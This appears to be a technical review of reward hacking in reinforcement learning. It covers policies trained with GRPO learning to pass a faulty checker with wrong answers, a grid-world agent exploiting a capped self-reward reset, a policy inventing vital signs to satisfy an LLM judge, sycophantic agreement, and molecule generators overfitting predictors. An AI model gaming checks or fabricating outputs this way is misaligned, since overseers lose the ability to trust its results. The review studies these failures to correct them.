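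| Responses | First base policy | After GRPO | Second base policy | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 69.5% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 98.8% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% | 31.2% | 0.5% |
| Accepted but wrong | 39.1% | 97.2% | 49.2% | 98.3% |

The ideal solution of the KL-penalised objective would be very different, because outputs with equal reward would keep their relative proportions from the base policy. On a prompt with the first base policy's average mix of answers, correct answers would remain about 44% of the accepted ones. Nearly every answer would pass, so the policy would be right about 44% of the time. The share of correct answers could not fall on any prompt, because correct answers already earn the highest possible reward.

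Without a penalty, many policies can earn a perfect score, including one that solves every problem and one that copies every hint. The reward is flawed because it does not distinguish between these two, but it does not score copying higher, so which policy results depends on how training proceeds.

### Why the false passes won

Moya and colleagues explain this route through the gradient of the reward, the direction in which small parameter changes raise the reward fastest. Their simplest example has one prompt and three possible responses: a correct one with probability p_G, a false pass with probability p_H, and a rejected one. Each response has its own parameter, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that parameter. The logarithm of p_H / p_G then changes at the rate

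(1 − p_G − p_H) · (p_H − p_G).

Both accepted responses earn the same reward, but the gradient raises the parameter of the more common one faster because the policy produces it more often. Any initial gap between the two therefore grows, which does not happen in the ideal solution.

This effect alone is too weak to explain the collapse. If the example's equations start from the first base policy's proportions, correctness rises to about 36% and then falls to about 28% by the time acceptance reaches 99.4%. The trained model's correctness ended at 2.2%.

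In a language model, responses share parameters, so training on one changes the probability of others. Let q be the share of false passes among accepted responses. Moya and colleagues show that q grows under exact gradient training when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0,

where s_G, s_H and s_N are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the correct, falsely accepted and rejected groups.

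They call the second term hack bias. It is never negative, and for given gradients it grows with q, the share of false passes among the responses that training reinforces. The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour false passes over correct ones. In the three-response example, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q, so false passes become more likely relative to correct responses once they make up more than half of the accepted responses. For the first base policy, they made up 56% at the start.

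Correctness can rise even as q grows, because acceptance is rising too. It falls only when the shift towards false passes lowers it more than the rise in acceptance raises it. In small simulations that started with two thirds of responses accepted, correctness rose throughout when q started at 10%, rose and then fell when q started at 30%, and fell from the beginning when q started at 50%.

Shared parameters probably helped the copying habit in the digit task, since copying passes on every prompt. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested this kind of sharing with a tiny transformer and 64 single-digit multiplication problems. Their checker accepted exactly one wrong answer to each problem, and they varied how many problems had the same one. Before training, false passes made up about 13% of accepted responses. Training cut this share to 2.5% when each problem had its own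 accepted wrong answer, but when all 64 had the same one, the share ended at 16% on average and varied widely between runs.

This happens because training on a problem that accepts a wrong answer raises that answer's probability, while training on a problem that rejects it lowers that probability. When problems share parameters, these changes carry over from one problem to the others. When Li, Pandey and Chen gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems with the same wrong answer no longer mattered. When every problem accepted the same wrong answer, tripling the learning rate raised the share of false passes by 60 percentage points. The ideal optimum does not depend on the learning rate or on whether parameters are shared, so these differences come from the learner.

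GRPO's normalisation can strengthen the reinforcement of exploits. A pass-or-fail reward has a fixed maximum, but a response's advantage also depends on how many others in its group pass. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for this in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. In a group of eight, a false pass has an advantage of 2.47 if no other response passes and 0.35 if six others do. A rare exploit is therefore reinforced most strongly on problems that the policy can't yet solve.

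### Which false passes do damage

Moya and colleagues taught the model the exploit from examples before GRPO began, and 39% of its responses were already false passes at that point. Their result shows that training can amplify a common exploit, but not that it will discover a rare one.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that random checker errors mostly slow learning, while false passes that the policy can learn to trigger may halt or reverse it. In one study, researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with correct verdicts. In another, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to use it.

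*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests that passed some wrong programs. The wrong programs looked like honest attempts, so the policy had no single trick to repeat. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out problems differed by only 0.20.

Reshaping the reward can't remove the harmful kind of false pass, because false and true passes would still get the same reward. Moya and colleagues prove more broadly that no method that uses only the checker's verdicts can guarantee fewer false passes without also losing correct answers. If the labels of the correct answers and the false passes were swapped, every verdict would stay the same, and so would the whole training run. An update that reduces false passes under one labelling would therefore reduce correct answers under the other.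 The limit also applies to KL penalties, which restrict how far the probability of false passes can move but contain no information about which accepted answers are wrong.

Fully checking some accepted answers supplies the missing information. Moya and colleagues did this during training and adjusted each update to make false passes less likely, while trying not to change the acceptance rate. Starting from the first base policy, correctness reached 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer and 95.2% when they checked a random quarter of them, an average of 72 per run.

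### A capped reward that the agent could give itself

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a bounded reward that used no learned model or faulty checker. In DoorKey, a small grid world, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal after t steps earns 1 − 0.9 · t/640, and failing to reach it earns nothing.

Metoyer added a second reward modelled on hunger. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step up to a maximum of 1, and falls when the agent does the corresponding thing. The drive D is the sum of the squares of the three needs, and each step earns

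D before the step − D after the step.

As with Delta, these differences cancel when added up, leaving the starting drive minus the final drive. The drive is never negative, so the total cannot exceed the starting drive, 3 · 0.5² = 0.75, whatever the agent does.

In some runs, the agent also had a reset action that set all three needs to zero. Pressing it on the first step earned the full 0.75, but repeated presses could not raise the total above that. Metoyer trained agents with PPO at two growth rates, with and without normalised advantages, and counted a run as solved if the agent reached the goal in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training.

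| Growth of needs per step | Advantages normalised | Solved with reset action | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1/160 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1/40 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| 1/40 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Total | | 2 of 80 | 71 of 80 |

In a second grid world, the reset action reduced solved runs from 20 of 20 to none. In DoorKey, it also made agents do worse with the second reward than without it. With normalised advantages, agents trained on the goal reward alone solved 11 of 20 runs.

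Solving the task earned more reward than missing the goal, so the score was not at fault. An episode that misses the goal can earn at most 0.75. Metoyer found the shortest solution to each of 200 layouts by exhaustive search, then calculated the discounted reward for following it with one or two resets on the way. At the growth rates in the table, the best of these routes earned at least 1.46 on every layout. The trained agents averaged between 0.69 and 0.72 on the same layouts. The best policy would have pressed the reset once or twice and still reached the goal.

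The calculation was necessary because the needs grow while the agent walks, which can make the second reward negative. At a growth rate of 1/20, which Metoyer did not combine with the reset action, the shortest route earned no more than 0.75 on 35 of the 200 layouts. On all 35, dropping the key and picking it up again once was enough to raise the reward for solving above 0.75.

The failed agents' choices were still nearly random, with an entropy between 95% and 99% of the maximum, so they had not learned a precise exploit either. They picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%. Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent that chooses among seven actions at random presses the reset about 91 times in 640 steps, which keeps its needs low and earns most of the 0.75 from the start. Almost all the reward it can still gain comes from reaching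 the goal, but a random agent seldom does so, and the frequent small rewards for pressing may obscure the goal reward.

Agents solved the task again when each press was penalised. With needs growing at 1/160 and normalised advantages, they solved it in 1 of 20 runs without a penalty, 3 with a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1 or 1. Metoyer had predicted that a penalty of 0.1 would be too low and that only about 3 runs would succeed.

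How fast the needs grow may explain why a penalty of 0.1 was enough. After a reset, the drive takes about 9 steps to climb back to 0.01 if the agent does not relieve it, and about 29 steps to reach 0.1. With a penalty of 0.01, an agent can press every ten steps and still gain from each press, but with a penalty of 0.1 it would have to wait longer than the shortest solution to any of the 200 layouts takes. The larger penalty thus made the task learnable, although solving it already earned more reward under the smaller one.

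The cap prevented another kind of exploitation in some runs. When Metoyer replaced the needs with a fixed bonus for every pick-up or door change, without normalising advantages, all 20 agents learned to pick up the key repeatedly, about 297 times per episode. With the capped reward, no reset action and no normalisation, none did. But with normalised advantages and needs growing at 1/20, at least nine of ten agents learned to pick up the key repeatedly, even though their reward from the needs averaged below −1 per episode.

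These experiments cover two small grid worlds and essentially one PPO configuration. Metoyer did not vary PPO's bonus for random behaviour, which could greatly affect agents whose choices stay nearly random.

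## A language-model judge that overrates rare outputs: correcting the score instead of reshaping it

In the digit task of Moya and colleagues, fully checking a random quarter of the accepted answers was enough to remove the false passes, because they were common from the start. Rare errors are harder to catch. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies a language-model judge that agrees with experts on almost everything the base policy writes but overrates a few unusual outputs. Experts who review a sample of the base policy's outputs will probably see none of the overrated ones, and training then makes those outputs common.

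Errors in the highest scores do the most damage, because the ideal policy multiplies each output's base probability by exp(score / β). In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how the effect of errors depends on where they fall in the ranking. When the proxy reversed the order of the best outputs, the win rate looked acceptable while the policy stayed close to the base policy, but collapsed as it moved further away. The win rate soon came close to the best achievable when the proxy ranked the best 10% correctly and misgraded the rest.

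In real training runs, an error's rarity matters too. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) found that policies first exploit the flaw with the highest product of two rates: how often the policy produces it and how often the judge accepts it.

### Two notes with the same score

In an example from one of the experiments by Dandapanthula and colleagues, a doctor told a patient that the vital signs "look completely normal" and gave no numbers. The policy's note of the visit listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and three other measurements. The judge, which scores notes for completeness, gave it 18 out of 18. A stronger model that checked the note against the transcript counted six invented values and rated the note's quality 0.5 out of 1.

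Suppose an honest note of the same visit also scores 18. The reward from a ceiling, threshold or sigmoid depends only on the score, so both notes get the same reward, and no such curve can make the fabricated note rarer relative to the honest one. If the honest note scores 17, any curve that keeps rising gives the fabricated note a higher reward, and a ceiling at 17 would only make the rewards equal.

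Fitting the curve to expert labels doesn't avoid this problem. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) converts a judge's scores into estimates of the expert's rating. Suppose that 1% of the base policy's notes with a score of 18 contain invented values, and that experts rate these 0.5 and the others 0.9. The fitted curve then converts 18 to 0.896. If training raises that share to half, the average expert rating for notes with a score of 18 falls to 0.7, but the curve still gives 0.896. The method therefore audits whether the curve still holds for a new policy, and a deliberately adversarial policy failed the audit.

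Flattening one part of a reward can encourage a different exploit. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models to answer questions from supplied documents, using low-compute word-matching measures of the qualities the judges score. A format penalty that levels off, a common remedy for gaming, raised the rate of verbatim copying to 0.99, compared with 0.27 for a cleaning step alone.

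### Choosing which outputs to label

Dandapanthula and colleagues obtain true scores for selected outputs and use them to correct the judge before the final training run, which trains the policy on the corrected judge. They study which outputs to score.

Let j be the original judge's score, r the revised judge's score and h the true score. The regret is the loss from training on r instead of h, measured by the KL-penalised objective with h as the reward. If training reaches the exact solution of that objective, then

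regret ≤ (1 / 2β) · coverage · variance of (h − r).

The variance measures how much the judge's remaining error varies across the distribution from which the labelled outputs were drawn. An error that is the same for every output has no variance and does no harm. Coverage is the largest ratio of an output's probability under any policy trained on a mixture of r and h to its probability of being chosen for labelling. If the base policy produces an output once in 10,000 times and training raises that to half the time, labelling the base policy's outputs gives a coverage of at least 5,000.

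The proof changes the reward gradually from r to h. The regret equals 1/β times a weighted sum of the error's variances under the intermediate policies, with weights that add to one half. Each variance is at most the coverage times the error's variance on the labelled distribution.

Nobody knows h in advance, so Dandapanthula and colleagues consider every reward within a set distance of j. For each output, they take the highest probability that any policy trained on one of these rewards would give it. They then divide these values by their sum to get the envelope distribution, which has the lowest possible worst-case coverage.

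Suppose one candidate reward leads to a policy that writes outputs A and B with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and another leads to a policy that writes them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. The highest probabilities are 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B, so the envelope gives A a probability of 53% and B 47%. Its coverage is 1.7. Labelling outputs from the first policy alone gives a coverage of 8, because the second policy writes B eight times as often as the first.

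To sample from the envelope, they first train a policy on the uncorrected judge. They draw outputs from this judge-trained policy and accept each with a probability proportional to

w = 1 / (s + (1 − s) · exp(−σ / β)),

where s is the output's probability under the judge-trained policy and σ is the largest error they allow for that output. This error has a fixed upper limit S, so w never exceeds exp(S / β), and dividing by that maximum gives the acceptance probability. If the maximum is 10 and σ = S, they accept an output with s = 0.5 only 18% of the time and one with s = 0.01 92% of the time. The sample thus comes from where training on the judge leads, with extra weight on outputs that the judge-trained policy still seldom writes.

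### One good output and four bad ones

A small model shows why ordinary sampling doesn't reveal the error. It has one good output, with a true score of 0, and K bad outputs, each with a true score of −1. The judge scores the good output correctly but gives each bad one a positive score. Labeling an output corrects the judge's score for that output only.

Take K = 4, a judge that gives each bad output 6, and a base policy that writes bad outputs 1% of the time, or 0.25% each. The judge is right about 99% of ordinary outputs. With β = 1, the ideal policy after training depends on how many of the bad outputs have labels:

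| Bad outputs labelled | Share of bad outputs after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 4 | 0.4% |

Missing a single bad output leaves the policy wrong half the time. Eight samples from the base policy contain no bad output 92% of the time, and finding all four bad outputs takes 833 samples on average. The envelope gives each of the five outputs a probability of about one fifth, so sampling from it finds all four bad ones in about ten samples. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that any method of choosing outputs needs on the order of K · log K labels in this model. Sampling from the envelope needs about that many, while ordinary sampling needs about that many divided by the base policy's error rate.

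The judge-trained policy also writes each output about a fifth of the time here, so labelling its outputs directly would work as well. That approach works badly when the judge overrates some outputs more than others. One simulation had one good output and four bad ones, which scored 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. With β = 0.5, the judge-trained policy writes the highest-scoring bad output 99.7% of the time. After that output's score is corrected, the policy writes the second-highest-scoring bad output 96% of the time. Labelling 64 outputs from the judge-trained policy left the regret above 3.4, compared with about 4.0 without labels, while labelling 64 outputs from the envelope brought it below 0.2.

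### Invented vital signs in clinical notes

In the clinical experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote notes from transcripts of doctor–patient visits, and Qwen3-8B judged them on nine required elements, each worth up to 2 points. GPT-5.6 Terra, a much stronger model, supplied the "true" scores, and no physician took part. GPT-5.6 Sol read eight labelled notes and rewrote the judge's scoring instructions to fix the disagreements it found. Dandapanthula and colleagues then used DPO to train the policy on the revised judge, with three seeds.

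| Policy | True quality (0 to 1) | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Original judge's score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.651 | 1.6% | 0.830 |
| Judge revised on ordinary notes | 0.563 | 19.8% | 0.875 |
| Judge revised on envelope notes | 0.658 | 1.0% | 0.852 |

The results after training come from the longest runs, which had 128 updates. The quality difference between the two revised judges is 0.095, with a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.150. Envelope labels prevented the damage, but the policy ended up barely better than it started. The fabrication was uneven. In one of the three runs with ordinary labels, 26 of 64 notes had three or more invented values.

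The editor could notice the problem even with ordinary labels. In one run, the instructions written from ordinary notes also warned against inventing vital signs, but they only limited the score for that element, while the instructions written from envelope notes gave it zero. The strength of the penalty may therefore have mattered as much as whether the editor noticed the error.

The experiment gives little support to the envelope's extra weighting. The benefit came from labelling notes written by the judge-trained policy. After 64 updates, a judge revised on notes taken straight from that policy had led to 1 severe fabrication in 192 notes and a quality of 0.680. A judge revised using the envelope had led to 4 severe fabrications and a quality of 0.666, and one revised on ordinary notes to 29 and 0.589. The first two methods labelled mostly the same notes, because Dandapanthula and colleagues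 had set the sampler to accept about 80% of the notes it drew.

An earlier version with older models, different scorers and a single seed showed the same pattern. Severe fabrication rose from 0.8% to 22.1% without correction and to 17.4% with labels on ordinary notes, but fell to 0.2% with envelope labels.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

In the second experiment, Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer. It had a short factual text and had to choose between the correct answer and the user's. It chose the user's answer 3.1% of the time. The judge was the same model, instructed to reward agreement with the user. The true scores came from an answer key that the researchers had checked against web sources.

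Because each question had only two possible answers, Dandapanthula and colleagues could calculate the ideal policy without training. At β = 0.25, the uncorrected judge raised the error rate to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the base policy's answers only reduced the error rate to 33.5%. The same number of labels reduced it to 2.1% when the answers were drawn from the envelope, and to 4.8% when they came from the judge-trained policy. Labelling both answers to all 58 questions took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base policy.

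Each label corrected only its own question, so the number of labels needed grew in proportion to the number of questions. Rewritten scoring instructions can apply to new cases, as they did for the clinical notes, but results on a few examples may mislead about how well a revised judge works. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a judge whose scores matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

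### How close the judge is to the truth

The envelope's guarantee holds only if the true score and the revised score are both within the chosen distance of the original judge's score. Dandapanthula and colleagues say this typically can't be verified. Testing it would require true scores for rare outputs that nobody has found yet.

When all scores lie between 0 and 1, limits wide enough to include every possible error automatically satisfy the assumption, but they also make the guarantee very weak. The clinical experiment used such limits. At an acceptance rate of 80%, its settings imply a worst-case coverage of at least 0.8 · exp(20), or about 390 million. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing about the trained policy, and the case for the method in that setting depends on the measured results.

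### Lowering the score of the policy's own exploits

A pessimistic reward model needs no new labels. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and continue training it against its own favourites. For each prompt, the base policy writes 64 responses, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Training then adjusts the reward model r to minimise

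(average score of the picked responses − average score of reference responses) + λ · (prediction loss on the human comparisons).

The first part lowers the scores of the responses that the reward model currently rates highest. The second part, with λ = 10, restores a high score if the human comparisons support it. A response that scores well only because no comparison contradicts it therefore loses its advantage. Unlike a curve applied to the score, this can give different scores to two responses that started with equal ones.

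Xu and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model compared the summaries with human ones, giving these win rates:

| Reward model | PPO with a KL penalty | PPO without one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Pessimism prevented the collapse that removing the KL penalty had caused. The policy that scored 40.8% was 114 nats from the reference policy, so a large KL divergence did not by itself mean poor quality. But its win rate against human summaries was almost the same as that of a policy trained ordinarily with the penalty. When the two were compared directly, the judge chose the pessimistic policy's summaries 57.2% of the time.

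The theory assumes that some reward model of the chosen type matches the true reward, and that the comparisons cover the responses of a good policy. It applies to best-of-n sampling but not to PPO. If people preferred notes with invented vital signs in the original comparisons, pessimism would not correct that error. Pessimism can also lower the score of an excellent response that is unlike anything in the comparisons.

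Two related methods target responses that a reward model is likely to misjudge. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) searches for such responses and adds them to the reward model's training data. *From Curiosity to Caution* trains a second model on typical responses and uses its prediction error to lower the scores of atypical ones in best-of-n sampling.

### What correction costs

| Method | New labels of true quality | Extra work |
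|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | Enough to find a safe value | Almost none |
| Sigmoid | None | At least one reference response per prompt |
| Envelope labelling | 8 notes in the clinical experiment | A first training run on the uncorrected judge, sampling, and revising the judge |
| Pessimistic reward model | None | 64 responses per prompt and further training of the reward model |

Eight labels take little effort to collect, even if a physician supplies them. Training the policy twice takes more, and sampling from the envelope can also require a lot of computation. In the simulations with five outputs and β = 0.5, rejection sampling would have needed about 240,000 draws for each accepted output when the judge overrated all bad outputs equally, and 13 million when it did not. Dandapanthula and colleagues also describe training a policy to produce the envelope directly, but they have tested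 this only where they could list every possible output.

Making a reward model pessimistic requires access to its parameters, so this method can't be used on a judge available only through a company's interface. A sigmoid or a ceiling can still be applied to such a judge, because it requires only the score.

Neither study compared its correction with a shaped reward. In the clinical experiment, applying a sigmoid to the judge's score would have made little difference, because DPO used the score only to decide which of two notes was better.

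## Designing molecules against a learned predictor of their properties

Drug designers can check a molecule's score by laboratory measurement, for example of how strongly the molecule blocks a protein, so they don't need human raters or a language-model judge. But making and testing new compounds is slow and expensive, so they usually optimise against a prediction instead. They train a predictor on compounds that laboratories have already tested, then use a program called a generator to propose new molecules that the predictor scores highly. The predictor serves as the reward model.

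Generators exploit these scores too. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* describes this for docking, a simulation of how well a molecule fits a protein. A generator can raise the docking score by attaching long, flexible carbon chains that touch more of the protein, although these chains make the molecule harder to produce and worse at crossing membranes. *PairIT* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a policy to improve a starting molecule. Without a penalty for moving away from that molecule, the policy collapsed to structures that the predictor scored too highly, and its success rate fell to 0% on one task and 22% on another.

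### Reinforcement learning and search

Many generators write molecules as SMILES strings, which encode a structure in letters and symbols, so a network can produce them like text. Some generators train that network on the score, while others leave it unchanged or use no network.

| Generator | How it finds higher-scoring molecules | Type |
|---|---|---|
| REINVENT, DrugEx | Train a network to make high-scoring strings more probable | Reinforcement learning |
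| SMILES-LSTM | Fine-tunes a network on the best molecules it has just written | Close to reinforcement learning |
| Graph GA | Mutates and recombines molecules and keeps the best | Search |
| MSO | Moves a swarm of points through a numerical map of molecules | Search |
| ChemTSv2 | Explores a tree of partial strings, which a network completes | Search |

The SMILES-LSTM follows the imitation procedure that Russo analysed. REINVENT is the most established of these systems. According to *Generative Active Learning for Molecular Design with REINVENT*, AstraZeneca uses it in most of its drug discovery programmes.

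### Putting several properties on one scale

A drug has to meet several requirements, and the predictions come in different units, so designers map each one to a scale from 0 to 1. *Controllable molecular generation with fine-tuned flow-matching model* describes three curves built from σ(k · (s − b)), where s is the raw score, b the centre of the curve and k its steepness. The sigmoid rewards high values, one minus the sigmoid rewards low values, and the difference between two sigmoids rewards values within a range. For a range with centres at 200 and 500 and k = 0.05, a molecular weight of 350 scores 0.999, 200 scores 0.5, and 600 scores 0.007.

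Others use thresholds. Some tasks in the benchmark *GuacaMol* (2018) give a molecule the full score once its similarity to a known drug reaches 0.75. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Generating Covalent Inhibitor Candidates* (2026) clips every score to the range 0 to 1, and sets the score for covalent activity (the ability to form a permanent bond with the protein) to zero if the predicted probability is below 0.5.

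*Sample efficient reinforcement learning with active learning for molecular design* explains that REINVENT can combine a molecule's property scores by taking their geometric mean. A molecule that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has an ordinary mean of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, so the geometric mean ranks it below a molecule that scores 0.6 on all three properties. With sigmoid scores and equal weights, the geometric mean ranks molecules in the same order as a sum of log-sigmoids, which acted as a logical AND in the dialogue experiments.

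These curves bound the reward, but they mainly serve to make different properties comparable. *Controllable molecular generation* sets their centres and slopes from the spread of the scores and the desired training speed. A curve may therefore keep rising well past the score at which the predictor stops being reliable, which is the point Moskovitz and colleagues measured.

### Scoring designs with control predictors

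In 2019, Philipp Renz and colleagues checked for exploitation by scoring designs with predictors that the generator had not optimised against. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto describe and repeat this experiment in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (2022).

The data were public results from testing molecules against three proteins, with 842 molecules for EGFR (40 active), 667 for JAK2 (140 active) and 842 for DRD2 (59 active). Renz and colleagues split each dataset into two halves and trained three random forests. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, and its score here is the share of trees that classify a molecule as active.

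- The **optimisation predictor** learned from one half, and the generator tried to raise its score.
- The **model control** learned from the same half with a different random seed.
- The **data control** learned from the other half.

Graph GA, the SMILES-LSTM and MSO all raised the optimisation score, but the control scores ended up lower than the optimisation score on average and sometimes fell. This gap appeared even though the score was a share of votes and so couldn't exceed 1. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting peculiarities of one predictor, and they suggested stopping when the control scores stop rising. This is early stopping based on a control predictor, and it uses data that could have improved the optimisation predictor.

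### A gap that existed before optimisation

Langevin and colleagues measured how much the predictors disagreed before any optimisation. They set aside a tenth of each dataset, trained the three predictors on the rest, and scored the held-out molecules and chemically reasonable variants of them. The gap between the optimisation score and the data-control score grew with the optimisation score, reaching about 0.3 for the highest-scoring molecules in each dataset. On EGFR, the highest optimisation scores were between 0.5 and 0.6, and the same molecules had data-control scores below 0.2. The training data for each EGFR predictor included only about 18 active compounds.

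Selection alone can produce such a gap. A predictor's highest-scoring molecules include many that it overrates, and a predictor trained on different data will often not overrate the same ones.

To test whether optimisation had widened the gap, Langevin and colleagues drew control scores from set-aside molecules whose optimisation scores were similar to those of the generated molecules. The generated molecules' average control scores stayed above the bottom of the range that contained 95% of these draws. This test is lenient because it compares averages with a range for single molecules. If single control scores had a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the range would run from about 0.1 to 0.5. An average of 0.15 over 100 independent molecules would fall inside that range, although chance would almost never bring the average below 0.27.

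Langevin and colleagues also built two tasks on which the predictors agreed from the start. For JAK2, they used more trees and required at least three training compounds at the end of each branch instead of one, making it harder for a tree to memorise single compounds. For another protein, ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves. On both tasks, the control scores kept up with the optimisation score.

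But Langevin and colleagues had also started the generators from the molecules they had set aside, rather than from a random sample of a large chemical database, as Renz and colleagues had. This change may have kept the designs close to the predictors' training data. Pairing similar molecules also gives the two predictors similar training data, so they probably share errors. Even though the control scores were high, some designs from these tasks were still poor chemistry, with repeated tetrazole rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds.

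### Which reading the data support

The data support Langevin and colleagues' narrower point that a gap between the scores doesn't prove that optimisation made the predictor less reliable, because much of the gap existed before optimisation. The data do not establish the paper's stronger claim that exploitation does not explain the gap, and Langevin and colleagues concede that generators may still exploit biases.

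If the gap comes only from selection, it should slow the rise in real activity but not reverse it, as happens when scoring errors are normally distributed. If the generator finds molecules that the predictor misjudges more badly than any in the original data, real activity can fall. Control scores fell in some runs, which suggests the second explanation, but those scores are also predictions.

Kajino, Miyaguchi and Osogami (2023), in *Biases in Evaluation of Molecular Optimization Methods and Bias Reduction Strategies*, separate two sources of error in a design's predicted score:

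predicted − true = (predicted − unlimited-data prediction) + (unlimited-data prediction − true).

The unlimited-data prediction is what a predictor of the same type would give if trained on unlimited data from the same source. The first bracket reflects having too little data and using it both to train the generator and to evaluate it. The second bracket reflects what this type of predictor can't learn from any amount of data from this source, and it tends to grow as designs become less like the data. A control predictor of the same type, trained on data from the same source, can share this error, so agreement between the two predictors doesn't rule it out.

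A control predictor is also a poor measure of the first bracket. An ordinary test set provides known answers to average, but here the second half of the data must be used to train another predictor, which makes its own errors. For N training molecules, Kajino and colleagues show that these errors can shrink only as fast as 1/N, the same rate as the bias that the control predictor is supposed to reveal. Repeatedly resampling the data and retraining both the generator and the predictor reduces the error to the order of 1/N².

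They tested this with a reinforcement-learning agent that builds molecules through chemical reactions. A predictor trained on a large database served as the ground truth, as a gold reward model does. With 128 training molecules, the second bracket was about twice as large as the first. Training the agent to imitate the construction of known molecules reduced the second bracket but also lowered the designs' true scores.

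Designers still use independent scorers. *Hit Expansion via Localized Exploration of Synthesizable Chemical Space* (2026) optimised molecules with one docking program and rescored the best 50 with a separately trained model, GNINA. For two starting compounds, its designs had average GNINA scores of 6.29 and 6.23, against 5.91 and 5.51 for REINVENT's. The advantage held under a second scorer, but the test did not measure whether the molecules bind.

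### Designs tested on living cells

Rojas-Granado, Sánchez-Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Phenotypic AI-based design of cell-specific small molecule cytotoxics*, measured the real effects of high-scoring designs. They tested 11,053 compounds on six pancreatic cancer cell lines, trained predictors on the results, and used REINVENT in seven tasks to design molecules that would kill one kind of cell and spare another.

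They could not afford to make the designs, so they bought 45 compounds, of which 15 exactly matched designs and the rest were similar compounds that also scored well. Of the 45, 20 had the intended effect, and 18 were confirmed in tests at several doses. For comparison, they tested 56 high-scoring compounds from an existing library, of which 12 had the effect and 7 were confirmed.

The designs did better than library compounds with similarly high scores, whereas they should have done worse if optimisation had mainly exploited the predictors' errors. But the two groups were mostly tested on different tasks. Three of the seven tasks accounted for more than nine tenths of the tests on designed compounds but only about a quarter of those on library compounds. Buying from catalogues also excluded any design with no close relative on sale, which probably removed the strangest ones. The experiment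 shows that optimising a prediction can produce working molecules, but not how often the unfiltered designs would fail.

### Rewarding only reliable predictions

*A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) presents DyRAMO, a method that adjusts a molecule's reward according to how reliable the predictors are for it. A molecule gets zero reward unless it resembles the training data of every predictor involved. Chemists call the region where a predictor is reliable its applicability domain.

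The method measures resemblance by Tanimoto similarity, the number of structural features that two molecules share divided by the number found in either. If one molecule has 30 features, another has 40, and they share 28, the similarity is 28/42, or 0.67. A molecule's reliability for property i, written sᵢ, is its similarity to the closest molecule in that predictor's training data. The reward is

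weighted geometric mean of the property scores, if sᵢ ≥ ρᵢ for every property i, and 0 otherwise.

The thresholds ρᵢ are hard to choose in advance. If they are too high, no molecule may satisfy all of them, and if they are too low, the predictions become unreliable. DyRAMO therefore tries a set of thresholds, runs the generator, and rates the result by

(geometric mean of the scaled thresholds) · (average reward of the best 10% of designs).

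Bayesian optimisation then uses earlier results to choose promising settings to try next. Each search tried 40 of the 512,000 combinations possible with 80 values for each of three thresholds. Unlike the search by Moskovitz and colleagues, this one needs no new measurements of true quality, but it cannot show whether the chosen similarity makes the predictions accurate.

Yoshizawa and colleagues used ChemTSv2 to design drugs that block EGFR, a protein targeted in cancer treatment, while remaining stable in the body and crossing membranes. The search selected thresholds of 0.66 for blocking EGFR, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for crossing membranes. The chosen designs had a predicted pIC₅₀ above 8, meaning that a concentration below 10 nanomolar should halve the protein's activity. They also contained quinazoline, a structure typical of known EGFR drugs. Without the thresholds, the predicted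 properties still improved, but the designs did not resemble known EGFR drugs. The property scores in that run were also between 0 and 1, so mapping them to a bounded scale was not enough to prevent this.

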